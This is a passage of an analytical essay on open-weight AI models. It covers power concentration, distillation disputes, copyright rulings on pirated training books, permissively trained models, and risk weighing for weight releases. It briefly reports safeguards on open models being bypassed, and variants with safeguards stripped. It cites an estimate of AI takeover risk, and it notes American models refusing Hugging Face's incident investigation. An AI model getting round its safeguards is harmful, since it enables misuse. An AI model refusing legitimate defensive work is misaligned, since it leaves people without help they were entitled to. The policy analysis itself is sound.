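Users also depend on whoever trained the model. As Nobel and colleagues point out, a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2, because Meta did not publish the training data. Others can fine-tune a model, but only its developer can easily produce a much better successor. Meta's licence also requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the rivals most able to challenge Meta cannot use its models freely.

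Krikorian thinks control is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI assistant can read, remember and do. A company that has connected Claude Code to all its systems cannot replace it just by downloading a different model. He proposes building this software openly too, and keeping a second model ready. Without those steps, the availability of open-weight models does not make switching easy.

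### Chinese developers and political influence

Four Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai, made the four highest-scoring open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's November comparison. The best model from outside China was Inkling 2 Small, by the American company Thinking Machines, with 31 points. Mistral Large 4, from France, scored 26. A person who leaves ChatGPT for the strongest open-weight model is therefore likely to choose a Chinese one, and some Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Tencent and Alibaba, are already very large companies.

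In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports the country's open-weight developers, though he admits that outsiders cannot tell how much state money they receive. Krikorian describes their releases as part of a Chinese strategy to spread the country's technology around the world. If they are right, power may be moving from American companies to Chinese ones, and perhaps to the Chinese government, instead of spreading out.

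Publishing the weights limits that power. Moonshot AI cannot switch off a copy of Kimi on a hospital's own server or read the questions that doctors type into it. The company still influences what the model will and won't say, and it decides whether to publish the next version. Alibaba has already kept one of its strongest models, Qwen3-Max, only on its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Little money has moved to Moonshot AI so far. Taboga cites annual revenue of $300 million for the company as of June 2026, about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

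Investors expected Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese developers more than American labs. In the days around its release in July, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, fell by 35.1 per cent and those of MiniMax by 17.1 per cent. Futures contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0 and 1.8 per cent. Taboga attributes this to the Chinese firms selling little besides a model, while the American ones also had loyal customers, popular products and large computing capacity. Other news moved markets that week, including a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, and few people trade the futures, so the comparison only suggests that a strong open release may do most damage to other developers of open models.

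There is little evidence on how open-weight models affect closed labs' political influence. In July 2026, 35 companies signed an open letter warning Washington against restricting open models too heavily. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban that summer and decided against it. The episode shows that closed labs do not always determine policy, but their opponents were also powerful companies with reasons to support open-weight models. The signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter. Artzi points out that Nvidia has its own reason to want many developers, none of them big enough to design its own chips. The dominance of Chinese developers could help closed labs politically by letting them present restrictions on open models as a matter of national security.

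### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and tasks, then trains the student on its answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get those answers without a teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but closed labs' terms forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

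In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot AI, mostly on programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later did particularly well on those skills. The company has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. Artzi notes that some people enjoyed seeing AI companies complain about the theft of their intellectual property.

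The dispute grew in September, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences, and OpenAI published its first report on the subject. Chinese developers then released little of note for about two months, which critics took as proof that they could not advance without copying. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, published by DoNews, presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as the answer to these critics because the model cut the gap with the leading closed models from 12 points to 3 in October.

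Neither the quiet spell nor the recovery proves much. The gap had widened partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released strong models in September and October. Moonshot AI could also have trained K3.1 Pro on material it collected before the defences improved. Artzi noted in July that some observers doubted the accusations because of the timeline and because distillation may not work well enough, while others had found evidence to support them.

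For technical reasons, copying answers may not be enough. A student model learns from situations its teacher got into, so its own mistakes may put it in situations it never saw in training. If it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error in a task of *T* steps is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is about 10 per cent for 10 steps and 63 per cent for 100. Closed labs train their models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so the models practise recovering from errors. Copied answers provide little of that practice. The labs also hide most of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

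But a developer can start with distillation and then run its own trial-and-error training, so distillation could still contribute a lot despite these limits. Chinese developers have also made their own advances. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes their lower training costs to better model design, and suggests that American restrictions on chip exports may have pushed them to improve their designs. Distillation has probably helped them keep up, but the public evidence does not show how much.

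### If open models depend on closed ones

To the extent that open-weight models rely on distillation, they cannot fully replace the closed models they learn from. Training takes expensive chips, electricity and people's time, and Artzi says that if the accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." A campaign that cut most of the closed labs' revenue would then also remove a source of progress for the open models its supporters had moved to.

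This would not affect models people had already downloaded. Doctorow's typo checker would work just as well if OpenAI closed tomorrow. It would be a problem for anyone who needs open models to keep up with the best closed ones, such as a company choosing a system for the next ten years. The lag might grow from four months to a year or more, depending on how much of open models' progress came from copying.

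Before they lose much revenue, closed labs can also hide more of their models' reasoning, limit heavy users, or keep their strongest models for selected customers. These measures make distillation harder, but they also give researchers and the public less access to the most powerful systems. Competition from open-weight models might therefore make the labs more secretive without reducing their revenue much.

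People who share Hong's aim of publicly owned models could avoid this dependence by supporting developers that can train without a closed teacher model. That requires paying for computing power and research as well as downloading the results, so it is mainly a task for governments and large institutions. Others might accept the dependence because they want AI development to slow down. If closed labs had less to spend and open models had less to copy, both would improve more slowly. That goal is coherent, but people who hold it cannot also promise users a free model that will always be nearly as good as the best.

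## Whether open-weight models reward the taking of data

People who favour general refusal often object that using an open-weight model rewards its developer for taking other people's work. Someone who downloads a free model pays nothing, but money isn't the only kind of reward. A man who steals wine and serves it free at parties may gain friends and a reputation for generosity. If he steals to get those things, the guests reward the theft by turning up, but a stranger who finds a leftover bottle the next morning and drinks it alone does not.

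So using a free model rewards the taking of data if the developer gets something it wants from that use, and if the prospect of getting it makes developers more likely to train on data taken without consent. Whether a user is more like the guest or the stranger depends on what the developer gets.

### What developers gain from free models

The most obvious gain is revenue from related services. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi's weights and sells access to Kimi, and people who try a free copy may later buy the paid service. People who only run a model at home and institutions that use their own servers pay for none of this, but many institutions prefer to buy hosting from the developer or a cloud company. Money paid to a cloud company can reach the developer too. Court filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors, showed that Meta took a share of the revenue from some companies that hosted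 Llama, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

A good free model also improves a developer's reputation, which helps it hire. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open releases were popular with researchers and helped Meta recruit the best people. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point in an interview that July. A user who tells nobody about the model adds nothing to its developer's reputation. Doctorow told his readers that he used a model, but he named only Ollama, so the model's developer got no credit. Institutions add much more. Meta can point to Goldman Sachs and AT&T as users of Llama, and a university laboratory that publishes papers about a model advertises it to the people its developer wants to hire.

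Almost every user adds to the download count, usually without noticing, because sites such as Hugging Face count downloads automatically. Companies quote the totals, as Zuckerberg did in March 2025 when he announced that Llama had reached a billion downloads. A home user adds one or two, and can avoid even that by copying the file from a friend. An institution may add thousands, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, and a sensible investor would care more about paying customers.

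Developers also gain when others depend on their models and tools. Programmers who build on Llama find its faults and write software that works with it, and Zuckerberg told investors that this made it easier to bring outside improvements into Meta's own products. A home user adds little to this gain, because Ollama and llama.cpp run models from many developers and switching takes a few minutes. An institution that has fine-tuned a model, tested it and trained its staff to use it is much more likely to choose the same developer's next release or buy its paid service.

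Finally, widespread use can help developers in court and in lawmaking. American judges consider the public benefits of copying when they decide whether it is lawful. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case brought by authors, federal judge Vince Chhabria (2025) found that these benefits slightly favoured the company. A hospital that relies on a model also has a reason to oppose a law that would force the developer to withdraw it. A home user has a much smaller stake, and no judge or legislator knows about it unless the user speaks up or answers a survey.

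A private user of a local model therefore gives the developer little more than a download. An institution can contribute in all five ways, even without paying the developer, because other organisations notice what it uses and switching is harder for it.

Not all of this rewards the taking, though. A developer gets praise and downloads for releasing a useful model, and would get them even if it had asked every author's permission. The praise and downloads reward the taking only to the extent that unconsented data made the model better or cheaper. In Meta's case it probably did both. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, quotes an internal message in which a Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books." According to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an official summary of the ruling, Meta tried to license books from publishers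 and gave up when this proved harder than expected. People who praised or adopted Llama were partly rewarding that decision, whether or not they knew about it.

### Why companies publish weights, and why some stop

Companies' own explanations suggest they expect to gain from free models. In an open letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and wanted to make sure no rival could do the same with AI. He also expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and better, as they had when Meta published its designs for data-centre hardware. He argued that giving the model away cost Meta less than it would cost a company that sold access, because Meta earned its money elsewhere.

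Liang put more weight on culture. He thought secrecy would protect a company only briefly in a fast-moving field, and that its real advantage was its staff, who were proud to see others build on their work. OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, including that some customers needed to run a model on their own machines and that it wanted countries to build on American models. Sam Altman had admitted that January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights.

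These explanations are partly publicity, but they are credible because most of them describe a benefit to the company. They are also a problem for supporters who use Llama to weaken OpenAI. Meta wanted to prevent any rival from controlling AI, and these users help it do that even when they pay nothing.

The same companies publish less when their incentives change. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept later models private. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not even describing how it had built the model. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as its systems became more capable. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. None of these companies said it was withholding weights because of how it had obtained its data. Copyright suits give developers a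 reason to be secretive, but mainly about their data, because a list of sources is more useful to an author's lawyer than a file of weights.

### What the courts found about pirated books

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on the use of pirated books. Both cases depended on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A purpose very different from the original's, which lawyers call "transformative", favours the copier.

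In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from sites such as Library Genesis, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes the ruling that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library."

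Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated library for $1.5 billion before they went to trial. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives copyright owners about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and lawyers' fees. That is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, but reports that several people have appealed.

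The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, which leaves out most of the files Anthropic downloaded. The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying, but kept claims over what Claude produces and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic did not have to withdraw any model. At its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, it takes in $1.5 billion in about 17 days. The settlement made piracy expensive, but a company growing that fast might still have thought it worth the price.

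*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned an open-weight developer. Meta had downloaded books from similar pirate collections, known as shadow libraries, and used them to train Llama. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued. Chhabria ruled for Meta because training was highly transformative and the authors had not shown that Llama harmed sales of their books. He thought the harm could be serious, since a model can produce huge numbers of competing books without copying a sentence from the originals, but the authors had offered almost no evidence of it.

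Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge* quotes Judge Chhabria's warning that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. According to the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), Chhabria's view was that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of the authors' poor lawyering. Alsup had been much less worried about competition, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well.

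Chhabria also considered whether it mattered that Meta gave Llama away. Courts are more lenient towards non-commercial copying, so giving Llama away might have helped Meta's case. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, he found that Meta had built Llama for commercial reasons and stood to make significant profits over the next decade. That finding supports the critics' view that a free model can bring its developer commercial rewards. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for text would be against the public interest.

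One part of the case is unfinished. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually also upload pieces of it to others. The plaintiffs say that in doing so Meta itself distributed pirated books. *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a post on a blog that follows these cases, reports that the judge will not hear the main arguments on this until 25 February 2027.

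### The law in late 2026

The two rulings do not bind other judges, and higher courts have said little. The nearest precedent from an appeals court is Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, issued on 29 September 2026. ROSS, a start-up that has since closed, trained a legal search engine using about 25,000 practice questions and answers written by a contractor. Many were based on headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The opinion holds that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to replace Westlaw.

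The decision is bad news for developers whose models compete with the works they copied, but it may apply narrowly. ROSS's program only returned passages from judges' opinions and wrote nothing new. Copyright lawyers expect cases about generative AI to test the decision's limits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes so strongly. When there are only a few ways to state an idea, copyright normally leaves the wording free for everyone to use.

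Other rulings should follow. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American suits at the end of August. In New York, OpenAI has asked a judge to decide the fair-use question without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, has urged the judge to refuse, partly because developers can already buy licences to train on many works. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360 reported that the judge seemed open to the fair-use defence at a hearing in October (*Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a later one (*'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Williams (2026) wrote in November, in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, that the courts have not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

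People who choose a model because its developer acted lawfully therefore have little basis for that choice. A final ruling would not resolve the complaint about consent, since a developer can act lawfully without asking for it.

### Whether open-weight developers source data better

Meta and Anthropic both took books from pirate libraries, though only Meta published its weights. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but *Summary judgment, trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, February 2026) also listed pending suits against Stability AI, NVIDIA and Mosaic, all of which have released open-weight models. Being sued does not prove that a developer did anything wrong, and rich companies are sued more often. Still, none of these cases suggests that developers who publish weights are more careful about where their data come from.

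Publishing the data is different because it lets authors check whether their work was used. In 2020 the non-profit EleutherAI released a training collection called the Pile, which included about 196,000 pirated books. Meta's first paper on Llama, in 2023, named the Pile as one of its sources, and the authors who sued Meta relied on that disclosure. After that, Meta described its training data only in general terms. The public learned about Anthropic's library because a lawsuit forced the company to hand over records. Openness about data makes bad sourcing easier to discover, which gives developers a reason to stop being open.

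Anthropic, the closed lab, is paying about $3,000 a book after its case, while Meta has so far paid nothing to the thirteen authors in its case. The difference comes from the evidence and the two judges' views of the law, not from whether the weights are open. Still, for people who prefer free models because they want to reduce authors' losses, Llama is not obviously the better choice.

### Doing business with a firm that steals

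The philosopher Michael LaBossiere holds that it is wrong to knowingly do business with a firm that steals. This rule would be simple to apply to users of AI models, since no one would have to trace the effects of a subscription. If taking pirated books is stealing, the rule clearly covers a company that paid Meta for access to Llama, or a person who subscribes to Claude. The settlement raises the question of whether a firm still counts as one that steals after it has paid for what it took, and to answer that, most people would want to know whether it had also stopped.

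The principle doesn't easily cover a free download. Doing business with someone usually means exchanging something, and a person running Llama at home sends Meta no money and no data. The nearest thing to an exchange is agreeing to Meta's licence, which forbids certain uses and requires people who build products on Llama to display its name. A company that sells such a product is in a sense doing business with Meta, but someone who uses Llama to look for typos hardly is, especially if they got the file from a third party.

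Someone could widen the principle to say that it is wrong to knowingly use what a firm has stolen. That would cover the download, but it is a different principle, which relies on the argument that people shouldn't benefit from injustice. That argument has trouble with goods that cannot be returned, as the discussion of Butt's work showed.

The original principle is also too broad to help anyone choose. Many large employers have underpaid workers, and many companies have cheated their customers, so the principle makes a lot of ordinary shopping wrong. LaBossiere accepts this and reasonably concludes that people still have to decide which wrongs they will put up with. But that decision requires comparing how bad the wrongs are and how much each purchase contributes to them, a comparison the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

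### Models trained on permitted data

Several groups have trained models on material they had some form of permission to use, though they mean different things by permission. Supporters and critics of open-weight models often overlook this option and assume that people must choose between a closed model and an open one, both trained on data used without consent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Rule for the data |
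|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (2025) | 7 billion | 1 or 2 trillion | Public domain or openly licensed |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | Public web data, minus sites that opted out |
| SHARE (2026) | 3.9 and 14 billion | 28 billion; 96 billion so far | Wikipedia, old books and open-access papers, some by agreement |

Comma has the strictest rule on training data. Its text comes from the Common Pile, which EleutherAI built with universities and other groups to replace the Pile, its earlier collection that included pirated books. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, scientific papers, free software and Wikipedia. The team accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, including commercial use. It also tried to avoid "licence laundering",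 in which someone posts another person's work under a free licence without the right to do so, though nobody can rule this out in a collection that size.

The two Comma models did about as well overall as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which used similar amounts of training. On a broad test of school and university subjects, the Comma version trained on one trillion tokens scored about 42 per cent, compared with 35 for the first Llama. It was also better at programming. But it scored about 63 per cent, compared with Llama's 76, on a test of everyday common sense in which the model chooses the most likely ending to a short description. The collection is rich in science and code but has few blogs, chatty forums and hobby sites, where people describe ordinary life. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored about 77 per cent on the test of academic subjects,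 far above the Comma and Llama models.

Apertus follows a weaker rule but performs much closer to mainstream models. Its developers, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, used public web data and removed sites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. They applied the opt-outs in place in early 2025 to pages that others had collected years before, so they also removed pages whose owners had objected only after the pages were collected. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5 per cent on a set of general language tests, about the same as the 67.3 per cent scored by Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was then about a year old. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, scored 69.8 per cent. Apertus was weaker in mathematics and programming.

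Researchers at the same universities had already measured the effect of honouring opt-outs by training small models with and without the excluded sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge but a noticeable loss in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material and had opted out. So developers cannot fairly say that they must ignore opt-outs to build a useful general model, although some specialised models would be worse.

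The most recent of the three projects is much smaller. In *SHARE*, Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) describe the models they built for the social sciences and humanities at Erasmus University Rotterdam and the Open University. They trained the smaller model in 656 hours on eight processors, using 28 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number Ai2 used for a fully open model of 2.7 billion parameters. On their own test of predicting words in academic texts, the SHARE models came close to Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on about a hundred times as much text. The test favours their models because they designed it for their own field, and the larger model had completed only 15 per cent of its training by April.

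SHARE also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as consent. A few publishers, such as Open Humanities Press, agreed to supply texts. Most of the academic papers came from existing open-access collections. Anyone may read these papers for free, but not all of them have a licence that allows copying and adaptation, and few of their authors are likely to have expected them to be used to train a language model. This doubt is weaker for Comma, because people who chose an open licence agreed to uses they could not foresee. However, Comma gives none of the credit that many of those licences require.

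### What OLMo's data respect

People sometimes include OLMo, Ai2's family of fully open models, in this group. Loakman and Lin describe its training data, called Dolma, as "highly curated and ethically collected". It is fair to call the data highly curated, since Ai2 filtered it carefully and documented it in unusual detail, but "ethically collected" is doubtful if that requires permission, because Ai2 did not ask the writers. At least three-quarters of Dolma's first version came from web pages in Common Crawl, and the rest included posts from Reddit. Dolma's open licence covers Ai2's work in compiling it, not the pages themselves.

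Dolma respects some owners' wishes. Common Crawl's crawler obeys opt-out notices, so Dolma lacks pages whose owners had blocked the crawler at the time. Most of the code came from projects with permissive licences, and people can ask Ai2 to remove personal information. But Ai2 did not remove pages whose owners objected later, as the Apertus team did. The newer Dolma 3 is also mostly web text. OLMo is therefore a good choice for someone who wants to know what data a developer used, but Comma and Apertus are better for someone who wants the developer to have had permission.

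### What permitted data cannot yet provide

None of these models can replace Kimi or Claude for demanding work. They are too small, and their developers have spent far less on the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, use software and complete long tasks. More money could fix only part of this. Comma's developers ran out of suitable text and had to repeat much of their collection to reach two trillion tokens, while Alibaba had 36 trillion for Qwen3. Recent novels, journalism and textbooks are mostly under copyright, so a model trained without them has less information about current events and contemporary writing. Developers could license such works, but that would be expensive, and a group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for them.

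Developers often turn a base model into an assistant through distillation, training it on answers from another model that probably learned from unconsented data itself. Someone who wants permission at every stage has to check the source of those answers as well as the original training text. The Common Pile excludes text generated by such models, but an outsider who fine-tunes Comma into a chatbot may train it on that kind of text.

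For modest tasks, however, the permitted models are good enough. SHARE comes with MIRROR, a program that marks the words in a draft that the model rates as unlikely, so that the writer can decide whether each is an original thought or a slip. It writes no text itself. This is close to what Doctorow uses his laptop for. A model trained on scholarly English might flag too many words in a novelist's blog, but an 8-billion-parameter Apertus also runs on a good laptop and can look for typos directly. A user with such needs can avoid both paying a closed lab and choosing a developer that ignored authors' objections.

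OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee in 2023 that training leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. Every institution that does real work with Apertus or Comma makes it harder for developers to persuade legislators that useful AI depends on taking work without permission. The Swiss canton that translates with Apertus is a public example. A private user helps much less, because hardly anyone sees what runs on a laptop, but each download still adds to the count of a developer that respected some of the authors' wishes.

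## How a developer would weigh releasing a model's weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights chooses for everyone who might use them, and for anyone those users help or harm. The model is finished by then, so the baseline is the realistic alternative of keeping the weights private and offering the model as a service.

### What belongs in the account

The main benefits of releasing a model's weights are less concentration of power and wider access. Open weights have made older capabilities much cheaper, though they have done little to reduce the power of chipmakers and cloud companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add privacy, research and a wider say in what a model may and may not do. But they point out that the developer does not see how people use the model, so it misses information that closed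 labs use to improve theirs. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, counts 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. That is a lot of experimentation, although the counts do not show how many anyone uses.

The freedom to modify a model also makes misuse hard to prevent. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

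A developer would also consider accidents. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless material can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. If a fault turns up later, a company that hosts its own model can fix it for every customer at once, but a developer that has published the weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch.

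A developer that trained on data taken without consent should also consider that the rewards of a successful release can encourage it, and rivals who are watching, to take more data this way.

A developer can't recall published weights, so misjudging the misuse does more harm. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit, and the developer sees a three-in-four chance that misuse will do 1 unit of harm and a one-in-four chance that it will do 13. The expected harm is 4 units, so publishing at once is worth 6 on average. If the developer could wait and learn how much harm misuse would do, it would publish only in the good case, which is worth 6.75 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than a ninth of that value. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

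### Marginal risk

Some early studies reported that open models would give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but anyone could already find much of it on the web. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely culprits, works out how much of the harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. Then the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not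 show that open models had increased it.

Applying this method to different harms led to very different conclusions. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models on their own systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, people had already been harmed, and good defences were hard to find. The developers of an image model and a language model could therefore apply the same test and reach opposite decisions.

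The result also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. Releasing a model may add little risk compared with other open models, but a great deal compared with keeping it closed and well guarded. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, and warn against assuming that closed models are safe. They also say that their method cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh risks against benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

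### What has changed since 2024

The judgement about software flaws is out of date. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and acknowledged in its model card that the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Both use the same base model, and all of the improvement came from later training. So a developer that publishes weights also has to consider what a well-funded outsider could train the model to do. Tse and colleagues recommend testing for this before release by trying to bring out the worst the model can do.

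Closed models have also become harder to misuse than open ones. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts these models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That lag gives defenders who can use the closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

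A model that scores high on a test won't necessarily cause harm, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. But there are real cases of both misuse and benefit. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. More capable models have increased both the benefits and the misuse, so the case for release is not automatically weaker than in 2024, but a mistake in either direction now does more harm.

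Developers have begun to use marginal risk in their own decisions. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with other models. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the fine-tuned version scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people already had.

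Özcan and colleagues call this standard "a moving target", since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each add 5 per cent to the existing risk, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. Tse and colleagues make the same point and recommend reviewing the total periodically. A developer could do this by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with last month's models.

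### Models that could help cause a pandemic

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. He values the loss from each death, including wider economic damage, at $1 million to $10 million, for a total of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent to GDP compared with offering the same models only as a service, and Greenblatt doubts that they would.

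Greenblatt describes the number of deaths as very uncertain. He puts COVID's death toll at 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so 100,000 deaths a year would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some pandemics much worse than COVID. The estimate also depends on how many people would try to cause a pandemic. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive methods open to them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this small.

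He also assumes that closed models have good safeguards, since otherwise attackers could get the same help from them and open weights would add less risk, and that defences stay as they are. He thinks strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models at this level, and that leaving dangerous virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Tse and colleagues also consider filtering the training data one of the most durable protections for open models, because nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired, though a user may still be able to supply it from elsewhere.

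Even if Greenblatt's lower figure is ten times too high, the expected damage is still $10 billion a year. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were saving users at most $1.23 billion a year in 2025. Savings are only part of the benefit, and usage has grown since, but the comparison shows how easily the expected damage from a small chance of a pandemic can exceed the savings from cheaper AI.

Greenblatt calls the releases net harmful only if they do nothing to reduce larger dangers later. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that AI systems will take over from humanity, and that open models lower this risk by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. With those benefits included, he believes publishing would probably do more good than harm, although he would not campaign for it because it means "paying a large tax in blood". Someone who thinks a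 takeover is very unlikely could accept all his other numbers and conclude that publishing does more harm than good. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers had mostly worked with small open models and hardly used the largest ones. If so, a developer could provide much of the research benefit by publishing a small model and keeping its most capable one private.

### Open by default, or open in stages

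Brooks, former head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, thinks governments should permit powerful open models unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that can't be reduced more cheaply in another way. Besides developers, banks can limit harm by blocking payments to fraudsters, security firms by repairing flaws, and laboratories' suppliers by checking their customers. He argues that if open models have to remain less capable than the best closed ones, workers and small businesses will rent essential tools from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". He would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside tests before release, share the findings with government testing bodies and document how they weighed the risks.

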